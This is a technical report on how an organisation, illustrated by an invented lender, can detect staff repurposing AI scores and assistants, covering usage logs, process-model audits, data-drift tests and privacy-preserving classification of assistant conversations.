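The record ends when data leaves the software that tracks it. At the hypothetical lender, the record ends with the manager's exported spreadsheet, so it does not include the debt collectors. It also ends when somebody sends a screenshot, retypes a number or pastes an assistant's reply into an email. Lineage software that reads database queries would not have recorded any of the steps by which Copilot's nonexistent match reached the West Midlands Police report.

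An organization can still log who exported the data, which columns and how many rows they took, and when. It can require the exporter to name a recipient and a deletion date, and then treat the file as a new downstream consumer. Better still, it can ask whether the exporter needs the data in that form. The invented lender's manager only needed to know how many borrowers were in each score range to plan staffing. A table of ten totals, without names, would have been enough for that, and the debt collectors could not have used it.

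### Checking callers, then decisions

With these records in place, the invented lender can run two checks. The caller check compares the log with the approved-use record, which allows the support team's scheduling program 384,000 requests a month, give or take 5%, and allows nobody else any. The decision check ignores callers and asks whether limit cuts follow the scores. The results depend on how the card team gets its scores:

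| Source of the card team's scores | Requests from the scheduling program's credential | Requests from the card team's credential | Caller check | Decision check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own credential | 384,000 | 16,000 | Finds the card team | Finds the limit cuts |
| The support program's credential | 400,000 | 0 | Misses it, because 400,000 is within the allowance | Finds the limit cuts |
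| A copied table | 384,000 | 0 | Misses it, because the log matches the record exactly | Finds the limit cuts |

The caller check cannot detect reuse through the copied table, because the card team never calls the system. The support program makes its usual requests, a nightly job copies the scores, and the card team reads the copy.

For the decision check, an analyst matches the log of scores to the card system's list of credit-limit changes by customer number. Both tables also record times, so the analyst can find the customer's most recent score before each limit cut, whoever requested that score. This works even if someone copied the score, because the original request is still in the log and the cut is still in the card system.

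A match alone is weak evidence of reuse. The support program scores most borrowers every month, so almost anything that happens to a borrower will happen after a score. Even a strong link between high scores and limit cuts could arise without the card team using the scores. Customers in financial trouble get high scores, and the team might cut their limits because it noticed their rising balances.

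A sudden jump in the rate of limit cuts is much better evidence. Suppose the analyst finds that the invented lender's card team cut the limits of 5 of the 500 customers with scores of 58 or 59 (1%), and 336 of the 480 with scores of 60 or 61 (70%). Customers on either side of 60 are in nearly the same financial position, so a policy based on balances or missed payments should treat them similarly. The most likely explanation is that somebody wrote a rule that uses a score of 60 as a cutoff.

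If card staff only glance at the score before deciding, there may be no jump. The analyst could then check whether limit cuts cluster in the hours after each refresh of the copied table, which would be suspicious. The decision check can also detect the debt collectors' use of the scores. If they work through their cases in almost exactly the order of last month's scores, the collection records contain evidence of their spreadsheet, even though lineage tracking missed it.

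The lender has to decide which decisions to join to the request logs. The obvious place to start is the forbidden uses in its approved-use record. That list will miss uses nobody thought of, so for those the lender has to rely on other evidence, such as statistical tests on the logged inputs.

### Replaying the log against a process

The decision check tests one suspicion at a time. In *Purpose Control*, Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011) proposed a more general method, with patient records in mind. It describes how people behave when they pursue an approved purpose and flags behavior that does not match. Staff at Geneva University Hospitals opened more than 20,000 records a day, far too many for auditors to check by hand.

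The method has five steps:

1. The organization draws a process model for each purpose, which sets out the tasks, the role that performs each one, and the orders in which they can happen.
2. The system logs each action with the user, role, object, task, case number, time and whether the task succeeded. A case is one run of the process, such as one patient's treatment.
3. An auditor collects the entries for one case in order of time and starts at the beginning of the process model.
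4. For each entry, an algorithm checks whether the task is already under way or could come next. Where the model branches, the algorithm keeps every branch that is still consistent with the log.
5. If no branch can accept an entry, the algorithm flags the case. If it reaches the last entry without a problem, it reports no infringement.

In the paper's example, a cardiologist recruiting patients for a clinical trial opens records and declares the purpose as treatment, because declaring research would bring up only patients who had consented to research. Access control allows this, since cardiologists may read records for treatment. But treatment at this hospital starts with a general practitioner. The new case that the cardiologist opened for a patient called Jane contains only one entry, made by the cardiologist, so the algorithm rejects it immediately.

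A cleverer cardiologist might attach the reading to Jane's real treatment case. According to Petković and colleagues, this would work only during the short periods when the treatment process requires the cardiologist to look at her record anyway. To fake a whole case, the cardiologist would need help from colleagues in other roles. This is a fair defense of the method in a hospital, where treatment involves many people. It is weaker in an office where one employee does most of the process alone, and weaker still if an AI agent can carry out the missing steps in a second.

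The paper proves that the algorithm always finishes and correctly decides whether a log fits the process model, provided that every loop in the model includes something the log records. The proof does not establish that the model matches how people actually work. A doctor who discusses a patient by telephone leaves no log entry, and a doctor in an emergency may rightly depart from the procedure. The hospital log is an invented example, so the paper gives no false-alarm rate from a working organization.

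In the invented lender's support process, the scheduling program requests a score and either puts the borrower on the call list or marks them as not selected. An adviser opens the file of each borrower on the list, then calls or records a decision not to. If the card team requests a score and declares it as support, the case stops after the request. An unfinished case is not in itself an infringement, because the next step might still happen, so the lender needs a time limit, which the method allows. With a limit of ten working days, the method would flag a case for each of the card team's 16,000 requests.

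This check also misses a copied table if the lender replays only the support process, because every support case is genuine and complete. The lender would also have to model the credit-limit process, list the data that process may use, and log what the card program reads. *On Purpose and by Necessity* (2018) takes a step in this direction. Like Petković and colleagues, it identifies a purpose with a business process, but it also models the data that passes between processes. In such a model, a score that moved from support to credit limits would be an unapproved data flow.

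### What a log can prove about purpose

A process model lists the steps that belong to a purpose but does not explain why they belong. Tschantz and colleagues tried to supply the explanation. On their definition, an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible. They express this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning when outcomes are uncertain. The value of a situation *s* to someone who plans perfectly is

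V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where *a* is an action, *r* is how well that action serves the purpose, *P* is the probability that the action leads to the new situation *s′*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later benefits count for less. An auditor works out the best plans for the permitted purpose and checks whether any of them could have produced the actions in the log. The definition also excludes steps that contribute nothing, even if they cost nothing.

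In their example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice that the physician owns. In nine cases out of ten, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis, worth 12 units. If *γ* is 0.9, that diagnosis is worth 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 when counted from the start. Sending the clear X-ray away first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 12 × 0.9² = 9.72. No best plan for treatment includes sending away a clear X-ray, so an auditor who finds this in the log can conclude that the physician broke a rule allowing referrals only for treatment.

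A physician might send an unclear X-ray to the private practice because that is the best plan for treatment, or only for the fee, and the log would be identical. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone complied with a rule that permits only certain purposes, although an auditor can sometimes prove a violation. When a rule instead forbids one particular purpose, an auditor can prove compliance if the actions fit no plan for that purpose. If the actions do fit such a plan, the audit is inconclusive. The paper suggests that auditors with limited time should investigate actions that a forbidden purpose would explain and a permitted one would not.

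No method in this section can establish a person's purpose in using an output. The invented lender can show that cuts to credit limits jump at a score of 60, but no log can show that an adviser who opened a borrower's file was thinking about support. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm for checking incomplete logs. The algorithm automates checks of rules about timing, but somebody has to check questions of purpose and belief by other means.

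Tschantz and colleagues also tested their definition by paying people online to judge whether a hospital case worker had obeyed a rule to share records only for treatment. They analyzed 187 sets of answers. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed. When the plan was only to save money and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had not. The questions mentioned the plan outright, which may have encouraged people to consider it. Still, the result suggests that most people would consider what the card team was trying to do, which weakens any defense the team might offer that some customers were better off with lower limits.

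In practice, the planning definition is too demanding for the invented lender. A toy model of a physician that tracked only the last three actions had 16,250 states, and a single audit took up to 70 minutes on a small laptop. Faster computers would shorten the audit, but someone would still have to score how well each action serves each purpose. People also pursue several purposes at once, and Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) acknowledge in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that they cannot fully resolve this difficulty. The card team could say, perhaps sincerely, that a lower limit protects both the customer and the lender. Purpose control is cruder but more useful here, because an auditor only has to show that cutting limits is not a step in the support process.

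Asking for a declared purpose remains useful with either approach. Some false declarations are lies, but many come from employees who pick the first menu item. Investigators can still compare the declaration with later events, and a team that has declared "support call" 16,000 times will find it hard to argue that nobody told it what the score was for.

### Text from a general-purpose assistant

A score is easy to match to a decision because it is tied to a customer number. A reply from the invented lender's general-purpose assistant is harder to trace because it is text that an employee can paste, edit or paraphrase. The lender could label each reply with the date and a log identifier, and ask staff to keep the label when they copy the text into a refund record. Such a label would have helped the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but staff can delete a visible label, and hidden data in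 a document often disappears when someone pastes the text elsewhere.

A watermark is harder to remove by accident, because it is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Union's obligations to watermark AI-generated content apply from 2 December 2026. They will help modestly with detecting repurposing. The invented lender needs to know whether its assistant recommended the refund that a letter explains. A watermark can indicate that a machine wrote the letter, but the lender already permits staff to draft letters with the assistant. Rewriting also weakens a watermark, and a text as short as "Refuse the refund" can't hold one.

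The lender could instead compare its decision records with the assistant's logged replies, after excluding stock phrases that appear in every letter. If a refund decision contains a run of twelve words from a reply that the same employee received an hour earlier, the employee probably pasted it. This comparison would miss paraphrases, as well as cases where an employee reads the assistant's advice and types one word. To detect those cases, the lender would have to examine what employees ask, which is more intrusive.

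### Staff privacy and how long to keep logs

A log that can expose the card team also records much of what employees do at work. Javadi and colleagues write that under the EU's data protection law, network addresses, inputs and outputs are likely to count as personal data, while request totals probably do not. They add that a company often cannot tell which inputs are especially sensitive until it has processed them, and may have to treat them all as especially sensitive. For example, a customer's hardship letter to the invented lender may well mention an illness.

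The invented lender can run both checks without employees' names. The caller check needs only a total for each program, and the decision check needs customer numbers. If a check finds something, investigators could then look up an employee with a second person's approval. The lender should also write down what the logs are for, because using logs collected to detect repurposing for something else, such as ranking advisers by speed, would itself be repurposing. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that an organization may use personal data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or the law sets out a clear obligation or function.

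The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks or substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the organization using the system monitor its operation, according to the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. That organization must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers.

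These duties are not yet in force for most such systems. According to an article on Mondaq, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Small companies may still struggle to comply then. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of monitoring and log retention among the things they lack.

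The Act also leaves a gap for an organization trying to detect repurposing. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* says the high-risk category includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons". If the invented lender operated in the EU, it could argue that its score falls outside this category because it intended the score only for choosing whom to help. That argument would fail once the card team used the score to cut credit limits, but by then the lender might have no logs of how that use began, because it had assumed it had no duty to keep them.

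Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough at West Midlands Police, where the chief constable learned about Copilot after about four months. It is too short for an organization that reviews its models once a year, because half the evidence will have been deleted before the review. The invented lender could keep its scoring log for 13 months without needing much storage, since 400,000 entries of about a kilobyte each take up 0.4 gigabytes a month. Conversations with the assistant need more caution because customers describe their troubles in them. The lender could delete the text after six months and keep the rest of the entry, including who asked, when, and which decision followed.

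## Testing inputs and usage patterns for signs of a new use

A new use often involves different people. The borrowers whose credit limits a card team reviews probably differ from those a support team might call, and the difference can appear in the model's inputs. Banks already test for data drift to check that a model still suits their customers. They compare recent inputs with a baseline, usually the data they used to build or validate the model. The same tests can reveal a new use, but only if the analyst compares the right requests.

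### The population stability index

In credit scoring, the most widely used measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input into bins, such as income bands, and compares each bin's current share of the records with its share in the baseline:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

Here *p* is a bin's baseline share, *q* is its current share, and the sum runs over the bins. The two factors in each term have the same sign, so a bin adds to the index whether it grows or shrinks. If no bin has changed, the index is zero. By the customary rule, a value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes and criticizes this rule.

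Suppose one input to the invented lender's score is the share of a borrower's income that goes on debt payments. The lender chooses five bins that each hold 20% of the baseline. The card team mostly asks about customers with heavy debts, while the other 96% of requests still match the baseline:

| Debt payments as a share of income | Baseline | Card team | Added to the card team's index | All requests | Added to the pooled index |
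|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 20% | 5% | 0.208 | 19.4% | 0.00018 |
| Second fifth | 20% | 10% | 0.069 | 19.6% | 0.00008 |
| Middle fifth | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 19.8% | 0.00002 |
| Fourth fifth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 20.2% | 0.00002 |
| Highest fifth | 20% | 45% | 0.203 | 21.0% | 0.00049 |
| Index | | | about 0.51 | | about 0.0008 |

The card team's own index is twice the level that indicates a substantial change, but the pooled index is less than a hundredth of 0.1, the level at which most analysts would start to look. For small changes, the index grows with the square of the change. The card team sends one request in 25, so the pooled index is roughly 1/625 of the team's own. The team would have to send about 46% of all requests to raise the pooled index to 0.1.

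A significance test is far more sensitive. The chi-squared statistic divides each bin's squared change in share by its baseline share, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the number of records. For the invented lender's pooled requests, this gives 400,000 × 0.0008 = 320. With five bins, chance alone would produce a value above 9.5 only one time in 20, so chance is not a credible explanation for 320.

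Ordinary seasonal change could plausibly raise both measures more than the card team did. If holiday spending moved 1% of borrowers from the lowest bin to the highest, the statistic would be 400 and the index 0.001. An analyst who set the alarm low enough to catch the card team would then get a false alarm every December.

Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar warning about large samples. In their example, half of the 100,000 customers in the original data are men, and a later sample of the same size has 50.5%. A standard test gives this trivial change a p-value of 0.15%, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large only 0.15% of the time. They propose a measure of effect size that does not depend on the number of records, with an alarm level of 0.1. The invented lender's card team scores 0.30 on this measure when tested alone, but the pooled requests score 0.012.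 The analyst would no longer get an alarm every December, but would still miss the card team in the pooled data.

### Tests that compare all the inputs together

PSI examines one input at a time. Two groups of borrowers could have the same distribution of ages and the same distribution of incomes, even though the older borrowers are richer in one group and poorer in the other. PSI would be zero for both inputs. To see the difference, an analyst needs a test that compares whole records.

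The kernel two-sample test does this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. A common choice gives nearly 1 for two almost identical borrowers and nearly 0 for two very different ones. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define a distance between samples called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

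where *k* is the kernel and each average runs over pairs of records. If both samples come from the same distribution, an old record resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. To decide whether a result is too large to be chance, an analyst can shuffle the records between the two samples many times and see how often the shuffled samples give a value as large.

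The full version compares every pair of records, about 320 billion pairs for two months of the invented lender's requests. Gretton and colleagues also offer a faster version whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of records.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The analyst takes equal numbers of old and new records, labels them, shuffles them together, trains a classifier on one part, and tests it on the other. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time, and with *n* test records its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). An accuracy of 55% on 10,000 test records would therefore be ten standard deviations above 50%.

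The classifier's accuracy is easy to explain to a manager. If the classifier used only the debt input, its best strategy would be to guess "card team" for the top two bins. It would be right 65% of the time on the card team's requests and the baseline, but only 50.6% on the pooled requests and the baseline.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest looking at the records that the classifier labels most confidently, because these show where the samples differ. At the invented lender, an analyst could take the requests most confidently labeled as new and check who sent them. This would help little with the debt input alone, since only about 9% of the requests in the top bin come from the card team. Using several inputs together might narrow the search much further.

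Dilution affects both tests. If 4% of the pooled records come from the card team and the rest match the baseline, the true value of MMD² is 1/625 of its value for the card team alone. A more sophisticated test may detect kinds of change that PSI misses, but 96% of the requests it analyzes are still ordinary.

### How the tests compare in experiments

The classic comparison of these tests is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They took two standard collections of small images, altered them by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class, and ran each test on between 10 and 10,000 images. The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each output of a classifier already trained to sort the images. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, in this case the output's values on the original images and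 on the altered ones.

Shifts were harder to detect when a smaller share of the images was altered. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 84% of the shifts when every image was altered, but only 54% when one in ten was. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 66% of the shifts that affected a tenth of the data. The invented lender's card team accounts for 4% of requests, less than the smallest share in these experiments.

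When only a small share of the records has changed, Rabanser and colleagues suggested looking for outliers, meaning individual records unlike anything in the baseline. This probably wouldn't reveal the card team's use, because its customers are ordinary borrowers with more debt. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe the same difficulty using the example of an AI system that screens photographs of the retina for eye disease. If a hospital starts using the system mainly on one patient group that was already in the validation data, the mix of patients changes, but no single photograph is unusual.

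Koch and colleagues proposed shift tests for post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of evidence on a product's use and harms after its release. They simulated changes in a set of 130,486 retinal images. The classifier test performed best, reliably detecting shifts toward lower-quality images or toward patients with other illnesses after training on 500 to 1,000 images. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a shift toward patients of one sex 79% of the time. It also had more trouble detecting a shift toward Latin American patients, who already made up most of the data, than shifts toward smaller groups. A lender could similarly have trouble detecting a new use that concentrated on its most common type of customer.

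Other tests did better in two comparisons from 2026. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) gradually shifted people's ages in census records with 14 columns. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, the classifier test on at most 46%, and the kernel test on almost none. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) planted changes in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. A fast approximation to the kernel test did best, detecting 80.4% of the stronger changes with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on every batch, whether or not it contained a planted change.

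The set-ups explain much of this disagreement. Singh changed one column, which suits a test that examines columns one by one. A photograph's quality can't be judged from any single pixel, so Koch and colleagues needed a test that could combine many of them. At Trendyol, two columns of identification numbers always differed between the samples, and they dominated the results of the column-by-column test. The invented lender should therefore remove account numbers before testing. It could then run a simple test on each input and a classifier on all of them together, since the two have different weaknesses.

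None of these tests detected very small changes well. When Pullu and colleagues changed between 0.29% and 0.57% of the values in one column, the approximate kernel test detected nothing. They ran the experiment once, on one table, and planted the changes in an artificial outcome column, so this is not a universal limit. But it suggests that testing all the traffic together is a poor way to find a new use by a small team.

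### Testing each caller separately

The obvious remedy is to run the test separately on each caller's requests, using the caller identities in the log. The card team's index then rises from 0.0008 to 0.51, even though the statistical test is the same.

The baseline should be the population in the approved-use record. If the invented lender compared the card team's requests only with the team's requests from the previous month, it would see no change, because the team has asked about indebted customers since it started. Comparing a caller's requests with its past ones is a useful second test for detecting when a permitted caller starts using the system differently.

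These tests add the most for callers that already have permission. The lender's record already treats any request from the card team's account as a departure, so finding that account doesn't require statistics. But the support team's program could start sending requests about the acquired rival's borrowers under a valid key. If these were only a few percent of the program's requests, their effect on its overall statistics would be diluted, as the card team's was. The lender should therefore also split each caller's requests by features that matter to the approval, such as which company originally made the loan.

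Splitting the data produces small samples, which are noisy. Even when nothing has changed, PSI averages roughly (*k* − 1)/*n* for *k* bins and *n* records. With ten bins and 50 records, that is 9/50 = 0.18. In Singh's experiment, which had an alarm level of 0.2 and no drift, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 simulated days when each day had 50 records, and on 29 days when each had 100. At 200 records a day, it raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and from 300 upward it raised none. The invented lender could wait until a caller has sent a few hundred requests before calculating that caller's index. The card team sends that many in a day, but an employee who looks up two customers a week would take years to reach that number.

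### Usage patterns

Some evidence of a new use requires no customer data. Suppose the invented lender's support program runs every night, while the card team sends requests on 20 working days a month:

| Signal | Support program | Card team | Innocent reason for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 12,800 requests a night | 800 requests a working day | The lender gains customers |
| Time of day | Between 1 and 3 a.m. | Office hours | Staff rerun a failed job in the morning |
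| Batch size | One large file | One customer at a time | An engineer tests a repair |
| Fields requested | The score | The score and the current credit limit | The program has a new version |
| Repeated queries | Each borrower about once a month | The same customer several times in an afternoon | A slow network makes the program retry |

The request for the credit limit is the strongest sign of a new use, because an adviser choosing whom to call has little need for it. Repeated queries can also be a sign. An employee who scores the same customer five times, changing the balance each time, may be working out how far to cut the limit.

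These signals also help when the card team borrows the support program's credential and the monthly total stays within its allowance. Daytime requests on that credential would rise from almost none to 800 a day, which an analyst would notice from a simple hourly count. The lender could set an expected range for each hour as well as for the month.

Javadi and colleagues proposed signals of this kind in 2020 for companies that sell AI services. Their main example is face recognition. A high request rate, many faces in one picture or a growing number of different faces could indicate that a customer is watching a whole population. Repeated searches for the same face could indicate that the customer is tracking one person. Microsoft already restricted the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon's service detected no more than 100 faces in an image, though it was unclear whether Amazon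 had introduced its limit to prevent surveillance.

They recognized that a company can't list every misuse in advance. To catch the rest, they suggested comparing each customer's behavior with its own past and with that of other customers. For example, a customer that suddenly combines face detection with another service might deserve a closer look. They acknowledge that the comparison with other customers depends on most of them behaving properly. In a later poster, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, Javadi, Norval and colleagues group customers with similar usage patterns so that unusual ones stand out. An employer with only three teams using a system has too few to group, but it can ask each team what it is doing.

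The 2020 paper proposes these signals as reasons to investigate, which is the right way to treat them, but it does not measure how many misuses they would find. Cloud companies also have a legal reason not to look for misuse. In Europe, a company that hosts material passively may avoid liability for illegal activity it doesn't know about, and Javadi and colleagues worry that providers might prefer to "play dumb". An employer has much less to gain from ignorance, because the decisions are its own.

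The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* describes a closely related use of monitoring in health care, detecting when a clinic sends elderly patients' data to a model designed for children. It also warns that false-positive rates in anomaly detection are often 20–40%, but cites no study for this figure. Even a much lower rate could waste a lot of an investigator's time if most callers are behaving normally.

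### The same customers scored for a new decision

Suppose the invented lender's support team starts using its nightly scores to decide which borrowers may postpone a payment. The lender still sends the same borrowers' data through the same program at the same hour, so the usage signals don't change. Every *q* equals its *p*, so PSI is zero. The kernel test compares two samples from one distribution, and the classifier can do no better than chance.

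More data would not help detect this use, because the inputs are the same. Only the consequences differ. Previously, a borrower with a wrongly low score did not get a phone call, but now they may be refused a payment delay they need to pay the rent. To find this use, the lender would need to apply the decision check to postponed payments.

The tests also don't detect when staff rely more heavily on the system or copy its scores for use elsewhere, so an auditor shouldn't treat a report of no data drift as evidence that staff are keeping to the approved use.

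### Real shifts without a new use

Inputs can also shift when the system's use has not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a score that treats several recent credit inquiries as a sign of risk. If a new credit company enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its advertising, every customer gains an inquiry. The input shifts sharply, although the customers are no riskier and the lender is using the score as before. At Trendyol, every test produced a spike at one point that was unrelated to the planted changes. Pullu and colleagues traced it to a boundary between batches that cut across the daytime traffic pattern.

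Comparing callers over the same period can help separate these cases. If all of the invented lender's callers shift together, the likely cause is the economy, the season or a change in the data supply. If only one shifts, the analyst should ask the team responsible for it what changed. The reason may be legitimate, such as a new branch in a poorer town.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show that an alarm may mean little for a model's performance. They altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray models without changing the outputs. A test on the representations raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none. Someone monitoring accuracy could reasonably prefer the output test, but a change that doesn't affect the score might still matter to someone looking for repurposing. For example, if requests at the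 invented lender began to carry a credit-card product code that the model ignores, the code would be a valuable clue to who was using the model.

Running many tests creates false alarms even when nothing has shifted. If the invented lender had ten approved callers and tested 30 inputs for each one daily, it would run 300 tests a day. At the usual 5% significance level, about 15 would raise false alarms each day, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

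The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/300, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. With five bins, the chi-squared threshold rises from 9.5 to about 22.4. The card team's 16,000 requests still trigger an alarm, since they give a value of around 8,000. But an account that sent only 20 requests with the same mix of customers would average about 13.5, which is above the original threshold but below the corrected one.

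Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity somewhat. However, the paper's detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction. The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about 15 days in 30, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged fewer than 0.5 alarm days in 30. The software may already have been applying a correction. Correcting is still statistically sound, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much it helps.

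For large callers, the invented lender would do better to require a substantial effect, such as an index above 0.1, as well as statistical significance. That would stop a half-point change in one bin from raising an alarm just because the lender has many customers. For the smallest accounts, an employee can read all 20 requests in a few minutes.

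## Classifying what staff ask general-purpose assistants to do

The input to a general-purpose assistant is whatever an employee types, so it has no columns to compare with a baseline. At the invented lender, most requests are about letters, spreadsheets and meetings. The lender has to examine what staff write to find out whether they also use the assistant for decisions on its list of those needing separate approval, such as refunds and hardship requests.

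Suppose the invented lender's staff have 200,000 conversations with the assistant each month. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 42 full-time employees. A language model can read them very cheaply, and AI companies have published several accounts of doing this with their own users' conversations.

### From conversations to groups of uses

The invented lender could adapt the companies' methods as follows:

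1. Draw a random sample of conversations, or take all of them. A random sample avoids the bias in the VA's prompt collection, where staff chose what to upload.
2. Remove personal details. Before researchers at Microsoft received the conversations for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), automatic filters deleted phone numbers, email addresses, ZIP codes, and social security and credit card numbers. Filters like these won't catch "the customer whose bakery burned down in March", so the next step has to omit such details too.
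3. Have a language model write a short label for each conversation, giving the task and any decision it feeds.
4. Group similar labels and give each group a title.
5. Compare each group with the approved use. "Polishing letters to customers" is permitted, "judging hardship applications" is not, and somebody has to read examples from any group that is unclear.

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant, Claude, and now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system carries out the third and fourth steps. One model summarizes each conversation by answering a set question, such as what task the user wanted done. Another converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The standard k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings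 into clusters, and another model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio then arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the invented lender could process a month's conversations for about $100.

Clio's main advantage for detecting repurposing is that nobody has to list the possible uses beforehand. If managers at the invented lender began asking the assistant which advisers to promote, a cluster about promotions could appear even though promotion is not on the lender's list. Fixed categories are easier to compare from month to month. OpenAI used them in its 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT use, in which a model labeled single messages, using up to ten earlier messages as context. An organization can also combine the approaches. For Microsoft's workplace assistant, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues,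 2026) merged product managers' suggested categories with categories that software had derived from public ChatGPT conversations.

Counts and colleagues classified one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation and gave the model three of the user's other prompts as context. This is a reasonable way to estimate how common each use is, but it is poor at finding a particular misuse. If an adviser writes 20 prompts and asks who deserves a refund in only one of them, the classifier may never receive that prompt.

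OpenAI has since applied message labels to whole organizations. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations by work task. Writing, communication and information synthesis were the most common uses, and legal and financial work were among many others. The invented lender would learn little from those categories beyond the predictable fact that its staff discuss finance with the assistant.

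### Privacy steps, and what they hide

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model omits private information when it summarizes a conversation and when it describes a cluster. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster description that still contains private details. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters.

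These layers can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic patient chats they targeted. Outside auditors hired for an August 2026 pilot of Anthropic Insights could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. An employer should therefore restrict access to the summaries as well as the conversations.

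OpenAI used automated tools to categorize the messages in the 2025 study, and its researchers read none of them. Researchers who analyzed the data in a secure environment could see results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University. Microsoft's minimum was five users from five customer organizations.

Minimum group sizes protect individuals, but they also hide the small teams that an employer most needs to find. If three advisers at the invented lender asked the assistant to judge hardship applications, any of these thresholds would remove them from the results. Anthropic faced the same problem. When it uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and lets only a few authorized staff see the results. The invented lender could publish totals for large groups and let two named investigators see those for small groups.

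### Topic, consequence and reliance

A classifier might try to identify a conversation's topic, whether the conversation contributes to a consequential decision, or whether the assistant's output will settle that decision. Topic is the easiest to identify and the least useful for detecting repurposing, because permitted and unapproved uses often share one:

| Topic | Prompt within the approved use | Prompt that feeds a consequential decision |
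|---|---|---|
| Refunds | "Make this refund letter friendlier" | "Does this customer deserve a refund?" |
| Hardship | "Correct the spelling in our hardship leaflet" | "Summarize this hardship application so I can decide today" |
| Hiring | "Shorten this job advertisement" | "Rank these five applicants" |
| Credit limits | "Turn these notes on credit limits into a memo" | "What limit would you give someone with these bank statements?" |

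A topic classifier would assign both prompts in each row to the same category. Flagging every mention of refunds would mostly catch people writing letters, and flagging words such as "deserve" would miss the hardship summary.

Even the prompts on the right don't show how much staff rely on the assistant's answer. If a manager asks the assistant to rank five applicants, the prompt and reply would be the same whether the manager then interviews all five and ignores the ranking or rejects four without reading their applications.

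### How accurate the labels are

There is fairly good evidence that models can classify conversations by topic. Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A model wrote those conversations to fit the categories, so they are probably tidier than what a hurried adviser types, and the invented lender should expect lower accuracy. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), three models labeled 200 everyday conversations by topic with 77% to 84% accuracy.

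Many studies report agreement with human labelers as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people give 90% of conversations the same label, and chance alone would produce 80% agreement, kappa is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

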